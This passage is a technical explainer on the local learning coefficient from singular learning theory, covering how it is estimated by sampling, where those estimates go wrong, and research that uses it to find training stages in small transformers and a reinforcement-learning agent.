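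The LLC doesn't depend on the constant $c$, so, unlike curvature, it isn't sensitive to how the weights are scaled. For the rescaled ReLU neuron with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, it is ½ both before and after the rescaling. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which can alter $c$ but not the exponent.

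### What Watanabe's theory adds

It isn't obvious that a complicated loss should have such an exponent at all, especially where its set of minima crosses itself. Sumio Watanabe showed that it does, in a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a short account of the result. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, then

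$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is a rational number and $m$, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number.

The proof uses resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry. This theorem guarantees new coordinates in which the excess loss is, up to a positive factor, a product of even powers $s_1^{2k_1}\cdots s_d^{2k_d}$. The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor proportional to $|s_1^{h_1}\cdots s_d^{h_d}|$. Each coordinate that appears in the loss gives a candidate exponent $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The LLC is the smallest candidate, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum.

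The loss $u^2v^2$ is already a product, and both coordinates give ½, so the LLC is ½. Because the coordinates tie, the area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\epsilon)$. The loss $u^2+v^2$ first needs the substitution $u=s$, $v=st$, which turns it into $s^2(1+t^2)$ and multiplies areas by $|s|$. The LLC is then $(1+1)/2=1$, which matches the area of the disc.

Watanabe also related this exponent to the expected error of a Bayesian learner, which averages predictions over a probability distribution on weight settings, called the posterior. After $n$ examples, the expected error on new data, measured as a KL divergence from the truth, is about $\lambda/n$. For a regular model it would be $d/(2n)$, so $2\lambda$ acts as the effective number of weights. The exponent also replaces $d/2$ in the formula for the free energy, which Bayesians use to compare models. Levine notes that it is still unknown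 whether ordinary training by gradient descent favours the same solutions.

A low LLC does not necessarily mean a simple algorithm. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, $f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ copies its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. Near $w=0$ the model computes the lookup table, and its squared error grows like $w^{16}$, so the LLC is 1/16. At $w=1$ it copies its input, and the LLC is ½. The LLC measures how precisely the weights of this particular model must be set to compute a function. Lau and colleagues conjecture that a low LLC corresponds more closely to a simple algorithm in real networks, because their weights act more like source code than like a switch between two existing functions.

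### Estimating the exponent by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained network. They draw the samples from the localized posterior,

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-a\,L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),\qquad a=n\beta$$

where $L$ is the average loss over $n$ examples. The first term favours weights with low loss, and the second favours weights close to $w^*$. The estimate is

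$$\hat\lambda=a\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\right)$$

which is the average rise in loss across the samples, multiplied by $a$.

We can see why this recovers the exponent by first ignoring the second term of the posterior. If the volume with excess loss below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, the density of settings with excess loss exactly $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies this density by $e^{-a\epsilon}$, which gives a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/a$. Multiplying this mean by $a$ gives $\lambda$.

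Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples. Starting at $w^*$, it repeatedly changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{2}\left(a\,\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch of examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

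Estimating the coefficient requires choosing several settings, including the inverse temperature $\beta$, which enters through $a$ and controls how strongly the samples favour low loss. In theory, the factor $a$ in front cancels its effect on the average. Watanabe's theorem uses $\beta=1/\log n$. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, could not get stable estimates with this value for the Pythia language models, so they used $a=30$.

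The localization strength $\gamma$ controls how strongly the samples are pulled back towards $w^*$. If it is too weak, the sampler may move to a region with lower loss, and if it is too strong, the pull outweighs the gradient of the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tested different sampler settings on the same trained model and found a log-linear relationship between the estimate and $\gamma$. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings.

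Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If the steps are too small, the samples don't spread out far enough in the time available and the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make the loss overflow. They recommend computing the acceptance probability that a related, exact sampling method would assign to each step, and keeping its average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average suggests numerical error, which a smaller step reduces.

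A chain is one sequence of samples. Its loss should climb from the starting value and then level off, and the estimate should use only the samples after that point. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain in some experiments. Running several independent chains shows how much the estimate varies by chance. For Pythia-6.9B, the largest model Urdshals and colleagues tested, one LLC estimate took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end GPU.

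### What the estimate owes to curvature and to the settings

For a quadratic loss, one can calculate exactly what a perfect sampler would report. Let $\mu_i$ be the Hessian's eigenvalues and $x_i$ the displacement from $w^*$ along each eigenvector, so that the excess loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i\mu_ix_i^2$. The localized posterior is then a product of independent normal distributions, and $x_i$ has variance $1/(a\mu_i+\gamma)$. Averaging the excess loss and multiplying by $a$ gives

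$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{a\mu_i}{a\mu_i+\gamma}$$

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives a more general formula that reduces to this one at a minimum.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0. Two directions are constrained and one is free, so the true LLC is 1. The table gives the contribution of each direction under three choices of settings:

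| $a$ | $\gamma$ | Eigenvalue 100 | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.4995 | 0 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4995 | 0.455 | 0 | 0.954 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.500 |

With $a=10$ and $\gamma=1$, the estimate is about 0.95, close to the limit. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, it is half the true value, even though the loss is the same and the sampling is perfect.

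The estimate depends on $\gamma$ and $a$ only through their ratio, $\gamma/a$. A direction contributes almost ½ if its curvature is far above $\gamma/a$, almost nothing if it is far below, and exactly ¼ if the two are equal. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions with curvature above a threshold the researcher chooses. If every curvature is far below the threshold, the estimate is approximately $\frac{a}{2\gamma}\sum_i\mu_i$, which is proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

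Ten outliers in the spectrum can add at most 5 to the estimated LLC, however steep they are, while a million directions with a curvature of 0.001 add about 4,950 if $\gamma/a=0.1$. Most of the estimate may therefore come from the flat bulk, where Merullo and colleagues found memorised text.

Sampling can also detect what the Hessian can't. For the loss $w^4$, the quadratic formula gives zero, but the actual estimator with $a=10$ and $\gamma=1$ gives about 0.22, close to the true ¼. The loss $u^2v^2$ is harder to estimate. Cai calculates that a perfect sampler centred near the crossing point would give 0.43 with $a=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.25$, compared with a true value of ½. The shortfall shrinks only with the logarithm of $a$, so halving it would require $a$ to be more than a million times larger. The LLC is defined as a limit, but practical estimates describe the landscape at a finite scale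 that depends on the settings.

### Tests against known answers

The exact LLC is known for very few realistic models. The main exception is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its landscape is highly degenerate because many different sets of matrices have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks.

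Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula on 545 randomly generated networks with about a thousand to about 100 million weights. They tuned the sampler separately for each size. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at exact solutions and at trained weights.

This was good evidence, but the comparison was flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the networks were at randomly chosen ones, whose LLCs could be higher. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark with a known, exact LLC at each measured point. It includes special solutions with the lowest possible LLC, in networks of up to 100 million weights, and generic solutions, in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

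Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers and found that each could be right on average at some step size. With plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight, using the size of recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range. They also ranked networks by LLC better, which matters more than the absolute value when researchers compare stages of training. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these variants, RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its step is too large, the estimate can exceed $d/2$ by orders of magnitude, which is impossible for a true LLC. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSProp-SGLD better than plain SGLD when using deep linear networks to choose settings.

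All the samplers were biased. Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at generic solutions but consistently underestimated it at special ones, while both adaptive variants systematically overestimated it at generic ones. This complicates tracking the LLC through training, because a change in degeneracy could also change the error of the estimate.

There is also no proof that these samplers work. The usual guarantees assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, which breaks this assumption when $N \geq 2$. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open problem to determine which region the chains explore. In Pythia-1B, SGLD draws left the region where the model's predictions are preserved.

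Evidence from nonlinear networks is less direct. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tested a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons. On datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses every example at each step and corrects its own numerical errors. So estimating gradients from small batches did little harm there, but the true LLC was unknown, so neither method could be checked against it. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. Plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values without warning.

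### Why estimates can be negative

The true LLC is never negative, because the volume of nearly optimal settings can't grow as the tolerance shrinks, but an estimate can be negative if the network is not at a minimum. The sampler can then move downhill to settings whose average loss is lower than the loss at the starting point.

Consider a loss with slope but no curvature, $L(w^*+x)=L(w^*)+g\cdot x$. The localized posterior is a normal distribution centred at $x=-ag/\gamma$, so the average loss is lower than the starting loss by $a\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$. As Cai shows, the estimate is

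$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{a^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

Even a slight slope in the loss can spoil the estimate. In the example with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0, with $a=10$ and $\gamma=1$, a slope of 0.1 along the third direction lowers the estimate by 1, from 0.954 to −0.046.

Cai observed the effect in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The average estimate was −3,161 after the first pass through the data, became positive after the ninth, and was 373 after the hundredth. A positive estimate can also be misleading, because it may be the sum of a larger positive contribution from curvature and a negative one from slope. A rise during training could therefore mean only that the network is settling into a minimum.

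When estimates turn negative, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or stronger localization, but these can stop the sampler from exploring the landscape properly. Ji and colleagues measure change from the model's own predictions, which makes the slope exactly zero.

### Noise in the measured loss

The estimator multiplies a small difference in loss by $a$, so it also magnifies errors in the loss. If $a=30$ and the measured value of $L(w^*)$ is wrong by 0.1, the estimate is wrong by 3. Cai tested a much larger multiplier, $a=10{,}000$, on the toy loss $u^2$ and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each evaluation. With the lowest loss seen along the chain as the baseline, the estimate was about 11, while the correct value is ½.

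Another method needs no baseline. The gamma distribution that explains the original estimator has variance $\lambda/a^2$, so $a^2$ times the variance of the loss also estimates $\lambda$. But noise in the evaluations adds to that variance, and in the toy example it raised the estimate to 6.8, even with 64 evaluations averaged at each point. Cai's correction measures the noise from the variation between repeated evaluations at the same weights, then subtracts it. The corrected estimate was 0.58. The remaining excess over ½ comes mostly from the finite step size, since the exact value for that step size is 0.55.

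For the digit networks, the correction reversed the trend in the variance estimate between the 40th and 100th passes through the data. The uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. Noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value at the 40th pass. The correction does not remove the effect of slope, which raises the variance estimate. The corrected value also still depends on the settings. At the 40th pass, it ranged from 65 to 840 as Cai widened the region around the trained weights by a factor of eight.

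### Agreement with compressibility

The true LLC of large nonlinear networks is unknown, but researchers can check whether estimates of it behave as a measure of complexity should. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (the optimiser's tendency to continue in its previous direction). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum are all thought to favour simpler solutions, and each led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images.

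Urdshals and colleagues looked for a link with quantization, which saves memory by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of values. Rounding to a grid of spacing $h$ places the $d$ weights somewhere in a cell with a volume of about $h^d$. If the loss may rise by at most $\epsilon$, this cell should fit among the nearly optimal settings, whose volume is about $\epsilon^\lambda$. Equating the two volumes gives the number of bits needed for each weight:

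$$b\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

A network with a higher LLC should therefore need more precise weights. This argument is heuristic, because a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside a long, thin region.

They tested the prediction on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at stages of training from 2,000 to 90,000 steps. For each stage they found the coarsest rounding that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. The required precision increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC over large parts of training, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

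The fit is impressive, but it excludes some stages. More importantly, the estimated LLC and the required precision both tend to rise during training, and plotting precision against training steps gives similar curves. The correlation could therefore reflect a shared trend instead of a direct connection. Other forms of compression gave weaker support. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave results that mostly followed the predicted pattern, except late in the training of the 6.9-billion-weight model. Deleting attention heads gave results too erratic to compare with the LLC.

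The experiment also tests only how the LLC changes, not its absolute size. Urdshals and colleagues obtained LLCs in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and they regard these values as unrealistically low. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in the largest model would mean that each weight needs less than a ten-millionth of a bit at their tolerance of 0.5. The power law holds only for small tolerances, so 0.5 may be too large for the formula to apply. The values may also be low because, in the quadratic formula, directions with curvature far below the threshold $\gamma/a$ contribute little. With $a=30$ and $\gamma=300$ the threshold is 10, so a direction with a curvature of 0.01 contributes only about 0.0005.

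## Do changes in the learning coefficient mark stages of development?

If the LLC reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network learns something new. Singular learning theory predicts more specifically that, as data accumulate, a Bayesian learner should jump suddenly from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. This prediction does not directly apply to networks trained by gradient descent.

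### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner's posterior favours weight settings that predict the data well. But the probability of a whole region also depends on how many good settings it contains, so a less accurate solution can win if there is more room around it. After $n$ examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the region's minimum $L$ by much more than $1/n$ contributes almost nothing. The region's total weight is therefore about $e^{-nL}$ times the volume of settings within $1/n$ of the minimum, which shrinks like $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

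$$F\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

The region with the lowest free energy $F$ holds most of the probability. The loss term in $F$ grows in proportion to the number of training examples $n$, while the LLC term grows only with $\log n$, so a low LLC matters most when data are scarce.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network for which both terms can be calculated. It compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its good solutions represent features as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves one feature out and has a squared error of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon includes all six, with an error of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon is more complex because it fixes three more weights, each of which adds ½. In this model the loss $L$ is half the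 squared error, which gives these free energies:

| Examples | Pentagon | Hexagon | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.7 | 41.6 | pentagon, by about 360 to 1 |
| 1,010 | 83.1 | 83.1 | neither |
| 2,000 | 121.9 | 112.8 | hexagon, by about 9,400 to 1 |

The switch comes when $n/\log n$ equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss, which here is $1.5/0.0103\approx146$. The exact point is uncertain because the formula omits smaller terms, including one for the prior. If those terms favoured one solution by 3 units of free energy, the switch would move to about 650 or 1,340 examples, depending on which solution they favoured.

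Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed that this switch occurs. They also trained the network by gradient descent and saw "opposing staircases", in which each sudden drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each such jump in training.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for similar stages in transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They reasoned that the LLC should level off briefly whenever a network settles near one solution before moving towards another, so they used the plateaus in the LLC curve as the boundaries between stages.

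Their language model is the two-layer transformer with the known induction circuit. It has eight attention heads in each layer, no MLPs, about 3.4 million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of varied text. Training took about six GPU-hours, and estimating the LLC throughout training took about 200. The plateaus gave five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
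|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | use of position, common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no clear change |

The changes around step 900 fit the boundary best. At about that point, the model's predictions came closest to bigram frequencies (how often each token follows another), with a cross-entropy only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Until then, zeroing the vectors that encode token positions had barely changed the loss, but afterwards it raised the loss by increasing amounts. During LM2 the model also became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, such as those that make up "Linux".

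The development of the induction circuit fits the stages less neatly. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 began to attend strongly to the previous token in LM3 and continued to do so through LM4. In LM4, heads 1:6 and 1:7 learned to look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The model then got better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, a common measure of in-context learning (the ability to use earlier text to predict later text). But the circuit's heads had started to read from and write to the same directions in the residual stream near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed.

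Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the LLC fell in LM3. A falling LLC doesn't seem to indicate that an induction circuit is forming, because the LLC also fell between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer model, which cannot form that circuit. In LM5, the model was still learning, since the loss fell almost as much as in LM4, but neither the LLC nor the researchers' tests revealed much about what it learned.

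### Stages in which the network becomes simpler

The second transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied shows much larger falls in the LLC. It has 51,717 weights and learns linear regression in context. Each sequence contains up to eight examples, and each example pairs four input numbers with a noisy weighted sum of them. The weights of the sum, called the task, are new in every sequence, so the model must infer them from the earlier examples.

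| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicts about zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns from the examples in the sequence |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | many internal scaling weights reach zero |
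| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | no clear change |

Zero is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples, since the tasks average to zero. LR1 therefore resembles LM1, in which the language model learned the best prediction from the current token alone.

The scaling weights are part of layer normalisation, which standardises each vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many scaling weights in the last normalisation layer shrank to or near zero, and this collapse later spread to earlier layers. The model's output came to depend on only a few coordinates. Weights that act on the other coordinates then have little or no effect, which should lower the LLC. If each such weight lowers it by ½, the total fall of 56.4 corresponds to about 113 weights. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because many of the scaling weights became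 small without reaching zero, and Hoogland and colleagues did not establish that the collapse caused the fall.

The usual account of Bayesian learning doesn't predict these stages. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has lower free energy, so a Bayesian learner should rarely have preferred the more complex one earlier. Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem.

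### A general solution that forms and then disappears

The free energy formula gives a more precise prediction when researchers know the competing solutions. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained larger regression transformers (2.65 million weights) on a fixed set of $M$ tasks instead of an unlimited supply. Each task $t$ is a list of eight numbers, and there are two good ways to estimate it from the examples in a sequence.

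Ridge regression is the general solution. It assumes that the task could be any list drawn from a normal distribution. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ contains their outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the estimate is

$$\hat t=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The memorising solution instead averages the $M$ training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

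$$\hat t=\sum_{m=1}^M p_m t_m,\qquad p_m\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-t_m^\top x_j)^2\right)$$

Memorising always gives the lower loss on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows, and it does badly on new tasks.

With $M$ between 16 and 128 tasks, the transformers approached ridge regression and then shifted from it to memorisation. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose, with the minimum at step 2,570 for 16 tasks, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128. With 362 or more tasks, they reached ridge regression and stayed there for the rest of the 150,000 steps.

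This is the expected pattern if the memorising solution has lower loss but a higher LLC. Carroll and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating the LLC of the fully trained models. The LLC of the memorising models rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of $M$ where the temporary solution began to appear. This is good but incomplete support, because the LLC of the memorising models unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, and nobody could measure it for large $M$, where no model reached the memorising solution.

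A Bayesian learner would also eventually switch to memorisation for every finite $M$, but the transformers did not. Limited capacity, too little training or a loss of flexibility late in training might explain this, but Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also distinguishes two thresholds in a related task, with sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Above the first threshold of data diversity, the model finds a general solution at some point in training, and above the second it keeps that solution.

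These transformers are also a demanding test of whether the LLC marks stages, because the change of algorithm is known independently of the LLC. For some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the LLC spiked at about the step where the model began to move away from ridge regression. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weaker or absent. The switch then happened close to a decline in the LLC that occurred in all the models and may have hidden the spike. Someone with only the LLC curves would have missed some of the changes of algorithm.

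Another measurement did reveal the difference without labels. Carroll and colleagues recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and applied PCA to all the predictions together. The second component separated ridge regression from memorisation, although they had specified neither. Because PCA can produce similar curves even from random motion, they interpreted the component cautiously and relied on its agreement with the loss on new tasks.

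### Falling regret and rising complexity

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of the free energy formula with regret in place of loss. The proof covers optimal policies in predictable environments, and other solutions under an extra condition. The formula again implies that a simple policy can be favored at first and a better, more complex one later.

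They tested the prediction with an agent that searches for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent typically went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if it was on the way.
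3. It went straight to the cheese.

At each transition, regret fell quickly and the estimated LLC rose quickly. Across 25 agents, the LLC averaged 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (standard deviation 47) in the second and 329 (standard deviation 85) in the third.

The differences are large and in the predicted direction. But Elliott and colleagues defined the phases by the agent's behaviour, counting an agent as in a phase if its policy was close enough to a description they had written. They then compared the LLC across phases, so the experiment doesn't test whether the LLC could have found the phases by itself. They also chose training settings that produced both transitions as often as possible. With some other settings, agents skipped the second phase. The LLC did add information within the third phase, where it gradually fell in every run while the policy barely changed.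 Regret alone would give little sign of that change.

### How much the boundaries depend on the method

Hoogland and colleagues located the stage boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and finding where its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. A computer can do this once a person has chosen the spacing of the saved models, the amount of smoothing, whether to use logarithmic time, and how small a slope counts as a plateau, but the result depends on those choices.

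Four of the eight boundaries in the two tables are more robust than the others. At these four, the LLC changes from rising to falling or the reverse, so its slope must pass through zero on any time scale. At the other four, including the one at step 900, the LLC pauses and then continues in the same direction. Whether such a pause counts as a boundary can depend on the chosen tolerance. It can also depend on the time scale, because on a logarithmic scale the same change per step gives a slope ten times as large at step 10,000 as at step 1,000.

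The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, although in three of them LM5 split in two. All five stages of the regression model appeared in every run. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be random noise, but a systematic error in the estimates would also recur in every run.

A slope in the loss could cause such an error, because a gradient $g$ lowers the estimate by about $a^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$ in directions with little curvature. With the language model's settings, $a=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$, an increase of 0.33 in $\lVert g\rVert^2$ could lower the estimate by 1.57, which is the whole fall in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by keeping the samples close to the trained weights, but they acknowledge that there is no theoretical explanation for why the method should work away from a minimum.

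The curvature threshold $\gamma/a$ also differed between experiments. It was about 4.6 for the language model and 0.2 for the small regression model, so the sizes of their LLC changes are not comparable. In the experiments by Carroll and colleagues it was nominally 0.0003, but the length of the chains limited the estimate more than $\gamma$ did. In 4,000 steps, the samples along a completely free direction would spread to a variance of 0.2, whereas the localized posterior has a variance of 100. One standard test suggested that most of the chains had not converged, but the researchers kept the estimates because the averages at the beginning and end of the chains differed by less than 2% for 22 of the 25 saved models they checked.

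Both groups kept their estimation settings fixed throughout each training run. This makes the estimates easier to compare, but the settings may suit some stages better than others. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same random noise and batches for every saved model, which made the LLC curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

### Could simpler measurements find the same stages?

Recording the loss curve takes almost no computation, so the LLC is useful for finding stages only if it shows something the loss curve does not. In the regression model, the loss clearly shows the first two boundaries, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not the two later ones. The language model's boundaries are not clearly visible in its loss, which is an average over all tokens and can hide a sudden improvement on a few of them, such as those in repeated names.

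Measuring the loss on the right part of the data can make it more informative. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and found clear stages in the loss on the last token alone. The initial loss was close to the value calculated for a model that uses only statistics of three-symbol sequences. However, this method requires knowing which token to isolate.

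Curvature was less successful in the regression model, where Hoogland and colleagues found only one of the four boundaries by tracking the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and the sum of all its eigenvalues. But neither number measures how many directions are constrained, which the LLC estimate does approximately. Counting the eigenvalues above a suitable threshold would be a fairer comparison, and it might reveal the same stages without sampling.

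Researchers can also compare a network's internal activations at different points in training, which requires only ordinary runs of the model and no labels. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used this comparison and grammar tests to choose which training stages of several language models to study. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on one grammar test rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and the activations changed markedly over the same period.

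Researchers have interpreted the stages themselves, whichever curve they used to set the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues tested for previous-token and induction heads because *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had already described them in similar models. Without that work, the LLC curve would have been evidence that something changed between steps 6,500 and 17,000, but not that the model had learned to continue repeated sequences. Training changes many things at once, so a researcher with enough tests will probably find some change in almost any interval. Comparing the LLC boundaries with randomly placed ones would show how much better than chance they match the changes found by the tests.

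Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly matched LLC changes to known events after training, and that nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition. A stricter test would be to use the LLC to identify a transition before looking at the model's behaviour, or before the transition happens.

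## Can learning coefficients of single attention heads show what each head does?

The LLC of a whole network can show that something changed during training, but not which part. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues therefore measured the LLC of each attention head separately, and on chosen kinds of text. They used the small two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages.

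### Refining the coefficient by weights and by data

Let $v$ contain the weights of one head and $u$ all the other weights, with trained values $v^*$ and $u^*$. Weight refinement holds $u$ fixed at $u^*$ and moves only $v$. Data refinement replaces the training text with another body of text $q$, such as computer code, and uses the average loss $L_q$ on that text. With both refinements, the volume of nearly optimal settings is

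$$V_q(\epsilon)=\mathrm{vol}\{v\text{ near }v^*:\ L_q(u^*,v)-L_q(u^*,v^*)<\epsilon\}$$

and the refined LLC is

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V_q(\epsilon/2)}{V_q(\epsilon)}$$

This is the same exponent as before, written in terms of halving the tolerance. The estimator is also almost the same, except that SGLD updates only the head's weights and uses text from $q$ for both the updates and the average loss.

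The refined LLCs of separate parts don't always add up to the LLC of the whole. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, each weight has a refined LLC of ½, and the two together also have an LLC of ½. For the loss $u^2v^2$ at $u = v = 0$, each weight has a refined LLC of 0, because the loss stays at zero when only one of them moves, but together they have an LLC of ½.

Wang and colleagues used $a=30$ and $\gamma=200$, so each estimate is roughly half the number of directions within a head whose curvature exceeds 6.7. Each estimate is an average over 800 samples, so measuring all 16 heads at four saved models would take about 51,000 sampling steps, slightly more than the number of steps in the training run.

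### Labelling the heads independently

To test whether the curves reflect the heads' functions, the researchers needed labels that didn't come from the curves. They replaced each head's output with its average and, from 100,000 samples of training text, collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. A program then checked each prediction, and the token the head had attended to most, against templates for several patterns. The researchers had compiled some of these templates by reading examples, and they inspected the predictions that the program couldn't classify.

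| Heads | Type | What they help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | previous-token | repeated sequences, especially names and dates |
| 0:5 | current-token | unclear |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | multigram | set phrases, text after closing brackets or quotation marks |
| 0:7 | multigram (brackets) | closing brackets, starts of sentences |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | multigram | prices, dates, starts of sentences, news phrases |
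| 1:3 | multigram (brackets) | "neither … nor", question marks, abbreviations |
| 1:5 | multigram (brackets) | closing brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:6 | induction | repeated sequences with punctuation and symbols |
| 1:7 | induction | repeated sequences in ordinary prose |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Multigram is also the catch-all type for heads that don't fit the other three. The labels for the bracket heads, which also cover word pairs like "neither … nor", vary in quality. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the collected predictions for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7, so the label for 0:7 depends heavily on manual inspection.

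### Do similar curves mean similar functions?

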